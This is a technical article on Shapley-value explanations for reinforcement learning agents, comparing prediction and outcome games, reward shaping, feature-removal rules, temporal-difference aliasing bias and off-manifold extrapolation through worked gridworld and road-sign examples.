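The two items always get equal shares because either one is enough to tell the two junctions apart. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns, but both ways are equally good, so the sign contributes nothing to the return. It still lowers the value estimate because it shows that the vehicle has two turns left instead of one. At the second junction, a vehicle that ignored the sign would leave the map half the time and average (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The sign therefore adds 5 to the average return there, but the prediction game gives it only 0.5.

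These examples are deliberately extreme. Gridworld-A has a constant policy and tic-tac-toe has a constant value function, and Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are uncommon. They therefore also compared the prediction and outcome games in every state of a randomly built 80-state grid, and found persistent differences.

They conclude that value-function attributions have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". This is too strong, because in the dice game, for instance, a die has a negative prediction attribution exactly when the agent re-rolls it. The examples do show that one cannot infer a feature's effect on behaviour or return from its value attribution alone, since the same attribution can occur when the effect is large and when there is none.

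A feature's contribution to the agent's behaviour can also differ from its contribution to the return. In another small grid, Gridworld-C, the best move is north in most squares and east or west in the others. In state 5, the x coordinate contributes more than y to the probability of the best move, north, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst move, east, more likely. In state 2, the coordinates contribute equally to the probability of going north, but y contributes more to the return because an agent that sees only x is more likely to make the worst move. Explaining the probability of the chosen action leaves out what the agent would have done instead, which also affects the return.

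### How much is a coordinate worth?

A grid with five states shows how the outcome game works when the agent can return to the same state or fail to leave it. State 1 is west of state 2. States 2, 3 and 4 form a column that leads north to the goal, and the agent never visits state 5. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and goes east from state 1 and north from the others. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A, and a move into a wall carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. State 1 has an occupancy of 1/7, and states 2, 3 and 4 have 2/7 each.

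In state 1, an agent without coordinates goes east with probability 1/7 and north, into a wall, with probability 6/7. It chooses independently each time, so if the right move has probability p, it needs an average of 1/p attempts and wastes an average of 1/p − 1 moves. A fully informed agent earns 6 from state 1.

| Known in state 1 | Probability of east | Wasted moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
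| neither coordinate | 1/7 | 6 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| y | 1/3 | 2 | 4 |
| both coordinates | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The x coordinate alone identifies state 1, because the agent visits no other state with that x. The y coordinate alone fits both state 1 and state 2, and state 2 is twice as likely. Averaged over the two orders of adding the coordinates, x gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and y gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

In state 2, where the right move is north, the agent's return is 6.83 when it sees neither coordinate, 7 with x, 6.5 with y and 7 with both. So x gets +0.33 and y gets −0.17. Without either coordinate, the agent is fairly likely to go north, because north is right in most of the states it visits. If it sees only y, which places it in the bottom row, state 1 becomes more likely and it tries east more often.

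The outcome figures below come from Beechey and colleagues. The other two rows follow from the same occupancy distribution, with exact value estimates.

| Game | x in state 1 | y in state 1 | x in state 2 | y in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour (probability of the right move) | +0.76 | +0.10 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| outcome | +4 | +2 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| prediction | −1.19 | −0.52 | +0.31 | −1.02 |

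In state 1, both coordinates have positive outcome attributions and negative prediction attributions. Knowing the coordinates helps the agent move in the right direction, but it also lowers the prediction because state 1 is the furthest from the goal.

In the table, x also contributes eight times as much as y to the probability of going east, but only twice as much to the return, because the first improvements in p save the most moves. Raising p from 1/7 to 1/3 saves four moves on average, and raising it from 1/3 to 1 saves only two. When the agent can fail repeatedly in the same state, the outcome attributions are not the simple weighted sums that apply to tic-tac-toe.

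### Features missing in one state or in all of them

So far the agent has lacked features only in the state under explanation. Beechey and colleagues called this the local game in 2023 and also proposed a global one, in which the agent lacks the same features everywhere:

$$v^{\text{global}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

Here π_C is the policy that uses the averaged action probabilities in every state. The attributions still depend on the starting state s, and averaging them over the occupancy distribution gives one number per feature. Averaging over the initial states instead would give those states undue weight. The global game is useful for finding out which observations matter to driving in general, for example to decide which parts of a road system to improve, while the local game suits questions about one moment. The 2025 paper defines the outcome game in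 its local form.

In the five-state grid, the two versions give the following attributions.

| State | Occupancy | Local x | Local y | Global x | Global y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| average | | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

In state 2, the y coordinate is harmful in the local game and neutral in the global one. In the global game, knowing only y still makes the agent waste more moves in state 2, but it also helps the agent later, in states 3 and 4, and the two effects cancel exactly.

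Beechey and colleagues report global averages of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, which differ from the 0.86 and 0.36 in the table. Swapping the weights of states 1 and 2, so that state 1 has weight 2/7 and state 2 has 1/7, gives their figures. This is probably a mistake, because the agent passes through state 2 in every run but through state 1 in only half of them. It does not change their conclusion that x matters more than y.

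Prediction attributions average to zero for every feature, and by the same grouping argument, behaviour attributions average to zero for every feature and action. Outcome attributions don't have to, because the baseline in the outcome game is not an average over states, so the argument doesn't apply. Beechey and colleagues leave open how much the average of the local attributions tells a user.

### Shaping rewards

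The examples so far compare different games for one agent. One can also keep the agent's behaviour fixed and change its value function. Developers often add extra rewards to guide learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. One chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 in terminal states, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

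$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, these extra rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. The starting state's potential is only subtracted, so every return from s changes by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the consequences for any policy: V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s), Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s), and the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) stays the same. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

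The effect on the attributions follows from this result and the linearity axiom. The prediction game for the shaped task is the original game minus the game for Φ, and therefore

$$\phi_i(V - \Phi) = \phi_i(V) - \phi_i(\Phi)$$

The attributions of the value function change whenever Φ has attributions of its own, although the agent may behave exactly as before.

In Gridworld-A, suppose that Φ equals V: 8 in the lower row, 9 in the upper row and 0 at the goal. A move north from the lower row now earns −1 + 9 − 8 = 0, and a move from the upper row to the goal earns 9 + 0 − 9 = 0. Every square then has a value of 0, so all the attributions of V and of going north are 0 too, including y's attribution in state 1, which was −0.5. Going east is still worth 1 less than going north, so the agent still goes north.

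The potential can also create attributions. If Φ is V minus 10 in the left column and V minus 20 in the right column, the shaped values are 10 on the left and 20 on the right. The x coordinate, which had no attribution before, now gets −5 on the left and +5 on the right, while y still gets zero. In general, setting Φ = V − W makes W the shaped value function, and W can be any function of the state that is zero in terminal states, so the optimal policy does not limit the value attributions.

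Attributions of the gap between two actions, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), do not have this problem, because both terms change by −Φ(s) and the change cancels in every comparison state. Behaviour attributions stay the same as long as the policy does. Outcome attributions also stay the same, because Skalse and colleagues' result holds for any policy, including the less informed policy μ. Every coalition's return from s therefore falls by the same Φ(s), which leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.

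All this concerns exact values. A neural network trained on shaped rewards may have different errors, or even learn a different policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that the standard equivalence between shaping rewards and changing the initial value table holds for nonlinear function approximation.

The value attributions are right in both tasks. The shaped rewards define a different return, the critic predicts that return, and the attributions divide the prediction correctly. This makes them useful for studying the critic. But someone who uses them to learn why the agent goes north will get different answers for two agents that act identically, depending on how their developers shaped the rewards to speed up training.

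### How would the agent act with less information?

A weakness of the outcome game is that its attributions can depend heavily on how the less informed agent is assumed to behave, since nobody observes that agent.

The two agents from the earlier road sign example show this at the second junction. One uses only the direction, and the other can use either the direction or the distance. Both earn 9 with the whole sign and 4 without it. For the first agent, the direction gets the full difference of 5 and the distance gets 0. For the second, each item gets 2.5. The averaging rule in SVERL always gives each item 2.5 here, because it depends on how the features occur together and not on how the agent's program uses them. The distance therefore gets half the credit even if the agent ignores it.

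The attributions also depend on smaller details of how the less informed agent behaves. In state 1 of the five-state grid, the agent lacks features every time it is there, so it is no better informed after a wrong move. If it lacked them only for its first move and saw everything afterwards, it could waste at most one move, and the attributions would be 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y instead of 4 and 2. The agent could also always take its most probable action, as many trained agents do in use, instead of drawing one at random. With neither coordinate, or with y alone, that action is north, so the agent would walk into the wall forever. Without discounting, its return would then have no lower limit and the attributions would not exist.

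The outcome game can also depend on how the policy behaves in states the agent never visits. At the first junction of the road-sign example, the return is 8 for both turns only if the vehicle would drive competently on the route its normal policy never takes. A trained agent may have learned little about such states, so a random turn there could lower its return far more than the example suggests.

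Finally, an outcome attribution measures how much the existing policy gains from a feature, which may be less than a better policy would gain. If an agent goes north in every square of a maze, both coordinates have outcome attributions of zero, because the agent would perform the same without them. The coordinates could still be needed to solve the maze.

Beechey and colleagues chose the averaged policy because it can be applied to any trained agent without retraining. But it may not show an engineer how a vehicle would behave with a broken distance sensor. That depends on what the vehicle's network does when the reading is absent, and the averaged policy may act quite differently.

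## What does it mean to remove a state feature?

A critic can only estimate the value of a complete state, so Shapley attributions require a removal rule that defines the critic's output when features are missing. One rule averages the critic's estimates over states that match on the remaining features. There are several others, and they can give the same feature very different attributions.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model output they explain, and how they summarise the results. The Shapley formula specifies only the summary method. Covert and colleagues also set two conditions for a removal rule. When every feature is present, it must return the model's own output, and when some are absent, the result must not depend on their values. Blurring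 part of a photograph breaks the second condition because an object such as a mountain can still be recognisable. LIME, a popular explanation method, also breaks it when it replaces a missing category in a table with one of the other categories, because the replacement depends on the removed value.

### Hiding a feature or taking the thing away

Removing an obstacle from a driving agent's state could mean hiding it from the critic, hiding it from the agent, or clearing the road. These can have quite different effects.

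Suppose a vehicle chooses between two roads. The short road returns 9 if it is clear and −1 if it is blocked, while the long road returns 7 either way. The short road is blocked half the time. The only state feature is whether the short road is blocked. The vehicle observes this feature and takes the short road unless it is blocked. Today it is blocked, so V is 7.

| What we remove | Result without it | Difference the feature makes |
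|---|---|---|
| the critic's knowledge of the blockage | 8 | −1 |
| the vehicle's knowledge of the blockage | 3 | +4 |
| the blockage itself | 9 | −2 |

Without the feature, the critic's best estimate is the average of 7 and 9, so knowing about the blockage lowers the estimate. A vehicle that lacks the feature and follows SVERL's averaged policy takes each road half the time and earns −1 or 7, so seeing the blockage helps the vehicle. If someone clears the road, the vehicle sees that it is clear and earns 9, so the blockage itself lowers its earnings.

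The first two rows are the prediction game and the outcome game. The third replaces the state with a different one, which the vehicle observes in full, so no information is hidden. Taking a piece off a chessboard is an example, because the empty square is part of a new position. Some features can't be removed this way, since a vehicle, for instance, always has some speed.

Different meanings of removal are easy to confuse. Covert and colleagues compare feature removal with what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people look for causes by imagining that an event had not happened. But they add that these methods try to subtract the fact that the feature was observed. They also distinguish causes of the model's output from causes in the world, which are hard to establish from observational data.

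### Rules for hiding a feature from the critic

In the formulas below, $\bar C$ is the set of features outside coalition $C$, and $S$ is a state drawn from the comparison states. For an agent, the comparison states would normally follow the occupancy distribution.

| Rule | Worth of coalition C |
|---|---|
| fixed reference value | $V(s_C, r_{\bar C})$, where r is a chosen reference state |
| interventional, joint | $\mathbb{E}[V(s_C, S_{\bar C})]$ |
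| interventional, feature by feature | $\mathbb{E}[V(s_C, \tilde S_{\bar C})]$, where each feature of $\tilde S$ comes from a separate draw |
| conditional | $\mathbb{E}[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$ |
| retraining on each subset | $V_C(s_C)$, where $V_C$ is a critic trained on C alone |
| training with masked inputs | $\hat V(s_C, \ast)$, where ∗ marks a missing feature |

The first rule needs the least computation, with one evaluation of the critic per coalition. Many methods use zero as the reference, and LIME replaces parts of an image with grey. But zero is usually a meaningful value in a state. For example, a speed of zero means that a vehicle is stationary, and a coordinate of zero refers to a place.

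A special placeholder alone doesn't solve this. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless it was trained to, and the same is true of a critic. In their version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an "empty" token marks guesses that the agent has not made yet. On the first move, the empty bottom row gets large negative prediction attributions because it shows that the game has just begun. Using "empty" to mean "unknown" would therefore mislead the critic by indicating an earlier stage of the game.

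Joint interventional sampling, the default in the SHAP package, copies all the missing features from one recorded state, so they are consistent with one another but may not be consistent with the known features. Feature-by-feature sampling copies each missing feature from a different state, so the missing features may also be inconsistent with one another. One variant draws each feature uniformly from its possible values, regardless of how often the agent encounters them. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier researchers had applied SHAP directly to policies and value functions, implicitly assuming that the state features were independent.

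When the features are independent, both kinds of interventional sampling give the same result as the conditional rule. Covert and colleagues note that if the critic is also linear, setting missing features to their means gives that result too. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a neural critic with inputs such as position and velocity.

### One state under three rules

Suppose a state has two binary features that always have the same value, and the states (0,0) and (1,1) occur equally often. The critic computes V as 10 times the first feature. We want to explain its estimate of 10 at (1,1).

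| Rule | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference (0,0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 0 |
| interventional | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 0 |
| conditional | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

The reference rule replaces an unknown first feature with 0, so the estimate stays at 0 until that feature is known. The second feature never changes the estimate. The attributions divide the whole difference in value between this state and (0,0).

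Under interventional sampling, an unknown first feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even if we know that the second is 1. The baseline rises to 5, and the first feature gets the remaining 5. The second feature again gets nothing, because the critic doesn't use it.

The conditional rule differs in only one cell of the table. If we know that the second feature is 1, the first must also be 1, so the estimate is 10. Whichever feature joins first raises the estimate from 5 to 10, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 2.5. Although the critic ignores the second feature, that feature gets half the credit because it reveals the value of the first. The main dispute about these rules is whether this is a merit or a fault.

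All three calculations are correct and satisfy the Shapley axioms. Even a single rule leaves a choice of reference. With (1,1) as the reference, every coalition is worth 10 and both attributions are 0.

Joint and feature-by-feature sampling agree here because the critic uses only one feature. A second critic, which returns 10 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, gives the same estimates as the first in both states that occur. With neither feature known, joint sampling draws (0,0) or (1,1) and averages 5, while feature-by-feature sampling draws all four combinations equally often and averages 2.5. With one feature known to be 1, both methods average 5. Each feature's attribution at (1,1) is therefore 2.5 with joint sampling and 3.75 with feature-by-feature sampling.

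The conditional rule gives each feature 2.5 for both critics, since it uses only estimates for states that occur. The interventional rules also evaluate the critic at (1,0) and (0,1). These states never occur, and a trained network may return almost anything for them. The interventional rules give the two critics different attributions because the first critic returns 10 at (1,0) and the second returns 0.

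### Retraining on each subset

In 2009, Štrumbelj and colleagues avoided filling in missing features by training a separate model on every subset of the features, so that each model receives all the inputs it was trained on. But the four-by-four version of Minesweeper that Beechey and colleagues study has 16 features, so this method would require 65,536 critics. Retraining also means that the worth of a coalition no longer comes from the critic we set out to explain. If two networks differ slightly because of their random starting weights, the Shapley formula will assign that difference to a feature.

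In reinforcement learning, "retraining" can mean two things. One is to retrain only the critic, while the agent still acts on all its features. For the vehicle choosing between two roads, a critic trained without the feature would get returns of 7 and 9 equally often and learn a value of 8, the same value the conditional rule gives.

Alternatively, one can retrain the whole agent without the feature, as Shi and colleagues do for their counterfactual Shapley values. A vehicle that never observes whether the short road is blocked would average (9 − 1)/2 = 4 on that road and 7 on the long one, so it would learn to always take the long road. The feature's attribution is then 7 − 7 = 0 when the short road is blocked and 9 − 7 = 2 when it is clear. SVERL's averaged policy gives outcome attributions of 4 and 1 in the same cases. Retraining measures how much the information helps compared with an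 agent that has learned to act without it, whereas SVERL's policy imitates an agent that has not adapted.

Beechey and colleagues give several reasons for not retraining the agent. Training may fail to converge when the agent sees only part of the state. Even if it converges, the new agent has solved a different problem, and its policy may bear little relation to the original policy if that was suboptimal or did not come from rewards. Suppose our vehicle had been badly trained and always took the short road. On a blocked road it would earn −1, whereas a vehicle retrained without the feature would earn 7. The original vehicle ignored the feature, but its poor training alone would give the feature an attribution of −8.

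### Training one network with masked inputs

The conditional rule needs no retraining if there are enough recorded states to average over. This works in a dice game with 36 states, but not when features are continuous. Two recorded speeds are almost never exactly equal, so any one feature may be enough to identify the current state in the data. Every coalition except the empty one would then be worth V(s). In each ordering, the first feature to join would get all the credit, so each of the n features would receive 1/n of the difference from the baseline, whatever the critic had learned.

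A network can generalise across similar states instead. Beechey and Şimşek train one on states that the agent visits. For each state s, they choose a random coalition C, replace the features outside it with a value that never occurs in real states, and adjust the network to reduce

$$\bigl(V(s) - \hat V(s_C, \ast)\bigr)^2$$

The target V(s) is the critic's estimate for the full state. States that look the same once masked can have different targets, and the mean of those targets again minimises the squared error. The loss therefore stays above zero even for a perfect network, except in the unlikely case that the hidden features never affect V(s). The network outputs the exact mean only if it is sufficiently flexible, and only for states and coalitions that occur in training.

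The placeholder works here because the network learns what it means. But Covert and colleagues stress that the coalition must be chosen independently of the state during training. If training hid both features in the two-feature example only when the state was (1,1), the mask would reveal the hidden values, and the network would learn to return 10 for a fully masked input instead of the correct baseline of 5. According to Covert and colleagues, two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, violate this condition.

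Training the critic with masked inputs from the start also lets it accept incomplete states without a second network. This does not help with an already trained agent, and it may produce a different critic than ordinary training would.

### Observed returns as targets

The network can also learn from observed returns instead of the critic's estimates. Since V^π(s) is the average return from s, the variation between runs cancels out:

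$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_C = s_C] = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation for agents that see only part of the state. It also applies here, as long as the agent acts with all its features while the runs are recorded and the masking affects only the learner.

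Regression on V(s) gives the conditional mean of the critic's estimates, including their errors, while regression on returns gives the conditional mean of the true values. The critic's estimates are therefore the right targets for explaining the critic.

### Where temporal-difference learning can go wrong

Critics often learn before a run ends. In temporal-difference learning, the target for a state is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so the critic learns partly from its own predictions. This works well when the critic receives the full state, but if some features are hidden, its estimates can converge to something other than the conditional mean.

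In a simple example, each run lasts two steps and the agent has no choices to make. One state feature is a light, which is red or blue with equal probability at the first step and always white at the second. The other shows whether the run will end with a prize of 10 or with nothing. The light is red at the first step exactly when the run will end with the prize. There is no discounting, so V is 10 throughout a run with the prize and 0 otherwise.

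If the prize feature is hidden, the critic's only input is the light. The conditional means are 10 for red, 0 for blue and 5 for white, and regression on either full-state values or returns would recover them. Temporal-difference learning also gives 5 for white, since half of those runs end with the prize. But the first step brings no reward and always leads to white, so the targets for red and blue are both 0 + 5 = 5. The critic therefore learns the same value for all three colors, even though red and blue perfectly predict whether the run ends with the prize.

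The attributions change accordingly. In the first state of a run with a red light, they are as follows.

| Learning method | Neither known | Light known | Prize known | Both known | Attribution of light | Attribution of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regression | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| temporal-difference learning | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

More training would not help, because 5 is exactly where the method settles. If U denotes the learned estimate and S′ the next state, that point satisfies

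$$U(s_C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma\,U(S'_C) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

The conditional mean of the true values satisfies the same equation with V^π(S′) in place of U(S′_C). The replacement matters because U(S′_C) averages over everything that could have led to the next observation, including blue lights, even when we know the light was red.

Allen and colleagues describe U as the correct value function of a different, simpler task, in which the next observation depends only on the current one. Their example is a T-shaped maze where the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the end. An agent that sees only its current square no longer has that information at the junction. In the simpler task, turning either way therefore reaches the goal half the time, whatever the first colour was.

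Many critics mix the two targets, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the target depends only on the next estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the observed return. In the example with the light, the estimate for red is 5 + 5λ, which is 9.75 at λ = 0.95. Allen and colleagues use the gap between estimates learned with different values of λ to detect missing information. They prove that if any policy produces a gap, almost every policy does.

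Finding no gap between the two methods is less conclusive than finding one. In the Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours one after the other, and their combination determines which of two moves is rewarded. Each observation on its own has an expected return of zero, so both methods give the same result for every policy, even though an agent without memory lacks the information it needs.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) calls the resulting error aliasing bias and gives an upper bound on it. The bound depends on how far the learner's implied beliefs about the hidden part of the state are from the correct ones, at the steps where the learner relies on its own estimates. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates the bias exactly in a simplified model where the agent sees only part of the state.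 The bias shifts the policies that training settles on, and a critic that sees the full state removes the shift entirely.

The same remedy works for attributions. If the target for the red light uses the full-state estimate for the second step, it is 0 + 10 = 10, which is correct. The learner can still take masked inputs, as long as its targets do not come from masked estimates.

For the outcome game, Beechey and Şimşek use temporal-difference learning, because the agent's behaviour changes with the coalition and the critic's existing estimates no longer apply. This does not cause aliasing bias, because only the policy lacks features. The network that learns the returns still receives the full current state, along with the state under explanation and the coalition, so it can distinguish situations that look the same to the agent.

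## What happens when removal produces states the agent never meets?

Interventional sampling fills in missing features independently of the known ones, so it often produces states that never occur. Suppose an agent balances a pendulum, and its observations include the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle. These are 1 and 0 when the pendulum is upright, and 0 and 1 when it is horizontal. Combining the upright cosine with the horizontal sine gives 1 and 1, which no angle can produce because the squares of an angle's cosine and sine always add up to 1.

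Agents that play Atari games usually observe the last few frames together, since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. If removal replaces some of these frames with frames from a different moment, the ball can appear to jump across the screen and back. If the features are single pixels, a frame can show two balls or half of one.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the geometry of real data. If n features all depend on d underlying quantities, real data lie on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, and satisfy n − d equations. The pendulum has three features but only two underlying quantities, angle and speed, so its features satisfy one equation, cosine² + sine² = 1.

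The term "off-manifold" also covers states that are possible but that the agent never visits, such as an upright pendulum at full speed when the agent always slows it down near the top. The critic's estimate for such a state may be right or wrong because the state has a true expected return, whereas an impossible state has no return to estimate. Beechey and colleagues similarly argue that if a policy is queried at an undefined state, nobody can interpret the resulting change in behaviour.

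### Two critics that agree on every real state

Training compares the critic's estimates with targets only at states in the data. At other states, the critic's output depends on the network's design, its starting weights and how it generalises.

The earlier example with two features that always match shows how much this can matter. The states (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common, with estimates of 0 and 10. Let the critic return K at (1,0) and L at (0,1), neither of which ever occurs. For the state (1,1), joint interventional sampling and the conditional rule give:

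| Known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 | 5 |
| first feature is 1 | (K + 10)/2 = 5 + K/2 | 10 |
| second feature is 1 | (L + 10)/2 = 5 + L/2 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

Averaging over the two joining orders gives the interventional attributions:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\Bigl[\tfrac K2 + \bigl(5 - \tfrac L2\bigr)\Bigr] = 2.5 + \frac{K-L}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\Bigl[\tfrac L2 + \bigl(5 - \tfrac K2\bigr)\Bigr] = 2.5 - \frac{K-L}{4}$$

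The conditional attributions are 2.5 each, whatever K and L are.

With K = 10 and L = 0, the first feature gets 5 and the second gets 0. Swapping K and L swaps the attributions. With K = 50 and L = −50, the attributions are 27.5 and −22.5, although the critic's estimates for real states are only 0 and 10. All three critics give these same estimates, so no test on real states could distinguish them.

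The attributions add up to 5 in every case, so checking the efficiency axiom would not reveal the problem. Plausible attributions don't rule it out either. If K and L are both 1,000, each feature still gets 2.5 because the two errors cancel. The errors no longer cancel when each missing feature is drawn separately, because the baseline then also depends on K and L. If K = L, each attribution is then 3.75 − K/4, or about −246 for K = 1,000.

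The problem grows with the number of features. If ten features always match, half the draws produce an impossible state for 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions, all except the empty and full ones.

Two critics for the pendulum can receive different explanations even if neither behaves strangely. Suppose one computes its estimate as cosine² and the other as 1 − sine². They agree at every angle, but interventional sampling gives all the credit to the cosine for the first critic and to the sine for the second. Frye and colleagues show that this problem is general. Any equation that holds throughout the data can be rearranged so that one side is zero, and adding the other side to a model changes its formula without changing its output on real data.

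### How critics behave outside their data

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied this problem for unfamiliar actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called it extrapolation error, in which a critic assigns unrealistic values to state–action pairs missing from its data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting the agents act.

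In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from an expert. The agent soon learned to take actions the expert had not taken, because the critic overestimated their value, and the value estimates diverged. An agent that chooses its own actions will try an overestimated action and correct the estimate when the return is lower than expected, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't do this.

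*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how the error spreads in Q-learning. The target uses the highest estimate among the next state's actions, even if the data never include that action in that state. When that estimate is too high, the critic learns from an inflated target, and the error can spread to its estimates for earlier states, including those in the data. The conditional rule does not prevent this, although it still correctly divides the critic's output.

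Shapley calculations average the critic's estimates instead of picking the highest, so they don't favour overestimates in the same way. K and L could be too high or too low. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) examined actions in 10,000 recorded states and found that the critic gave high values to one group of unfamiliar actions and low values to another, partly because the training method is designed to treat the two groups differently.

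Some errors are more systematic. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes much of the overestimation to ReLU networks, which tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data, so estimates that are rising at the edge of the data keep rising. In tests on four datasets of robot and maze tasks, the recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the maximum size, depending on the dataset, while the actions that the trained critics rated highest averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Layer normalisation, a common remedy, hardly changed this.

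The same paper finds that extrapolation is hardest outside the region the data enclose. Spliced states can fall inside or outside that region. For example, the pendulum state (0,0) is at the centre of the circle of real angles, and (1,1) is outside the circle. In a small regression test, combining layer normalisation with larger rewards lowered the predictions outside the data relative to those inside. Two developers who scale their rewards differently could therefore get different interventional attributions, even after converting the attributions to the same units.

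A more accurate critic would not always help. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The critic learns only from finished actions. Steering the process with its gradient at half-finished actions worked poorly, and estimating the finished action first and using the gradient there worked better. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, Q is an exact formula, yet steering by its gradient at half-finished actions still leads to the wrong action. Part of the problem is therefore evaluating Q at half-finished actions at all, just as part of the problem with an impossible pendulum state is asking for its value.

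None of these experiments measured Shapley attributions. They show that critics can be badly wrong outside their training data, but not how often these errors distort an explanation in practice.

### Actions the agent never takes

The conditional rule uses only real states, but when it explains Q(s,a) it can still use state–action pairs that never occur, because the agent may never take action a in some of the matching states.

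In the earlier example of a sign that points left or right equally often, the agent always follows the sign and gets a return of 1. To explain the value of turning left at a left-pointing sign, we also need the critic's estimate for turning left at a right-pointing sign. Call it M. With the sign unknown, the average is (1 + M)/2, so the sign's attribution is

$$1 - \frac{1+M}{2} = \frac{1-M}{2}$$

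The true M is 0, which gives the attribution of 0.5 found earlier. But if all the critic's data come from an agent that follows the sign, every recorded turn has a return of 1. The critic may then learn to output 1 for any turn. M would then be 1, and the sign's attribution would fall to 0. If M happened to be 3, the attribution would be −1.

Averaging only over states where the agent turns left would give the sign an attribution of 0, because the sign always points left in those states. This would not explain why left is better here than at other signs. Random exploration during training is a better solution because it gives the critic some data on wrong turns. Attributions of V(s) don't have this problem, since V takes no action as input.

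### States with no comparison cases

Conditional expectations avoid states that never occur, so they also can't explain one. If a state's occupancy is zero, the probability of each matching state is undefined (0/0) when all the features are known. State 5 in the five-state grid from the earlier sections is such a state, and SVERL gives it no attributions. This is a problem because people often want explanations of unusual events, such as a vehicle's first accident, and the state just before the accident may be unlike anything in the vehicle's records.

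A partial fix is to use the critic's own estimate for the full coalition and the conditional rule for the rest. For the state (1,0) in the two-feature example, the estimates would be 5 with neither feature known, 10 with the first, 0 with the second and K with both. The attributions are then K/2 + 2.5 and K/2 − 7.5, so they depend on K again. The fix also fails if a single feature has a new value, such as a speed higher than any on record, because no recorded state has that value.

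Rare states have conditional expectations, but the estimates are poor. If only two recorded states match a coalition, the standard error of their mean is about 70% of the standard deviation among such states. The error is larger if the two states come from the same run and resemble each other.

The masked network described earlier has to extrapolate for states unlike those in its training data, just as the critic does under interventional sampling. This can go unnoticed because the network returns a number for any input. Beechey and Şimşek note that in large continuous state spaces the recorded states cover the occupancy distribution only sparsely, and they suggest learning a model of the distribution.

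Older data can help if an agent can't collect new runs. Beechey and Şimşek give more weight to recorded actions that the current policy is more likely to take, but this works only if the data contain the states that policy visits. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about learning values, where reweighting can't recover state–action pairs that are missing from the data.

### Learning what goes with the known features

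Frye and colleagues argue for keeping the calculation on the manifold. Their experiments use ordinary prediction models, not reinforcement learning agents.

The clearest test uses synthetic data, so the features that matter are known. Each data point has 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden quantity that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. With interventional sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this when there was little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional rule had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

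The explanations failed because the sampling meant to represent missing information created outliers. A case that combines readings of 0 with readings of 1 is an outlier, and the model correctly flags it. Frye and colleagues instead attribute the failure to uncontrolled model behaviour off the manifold.

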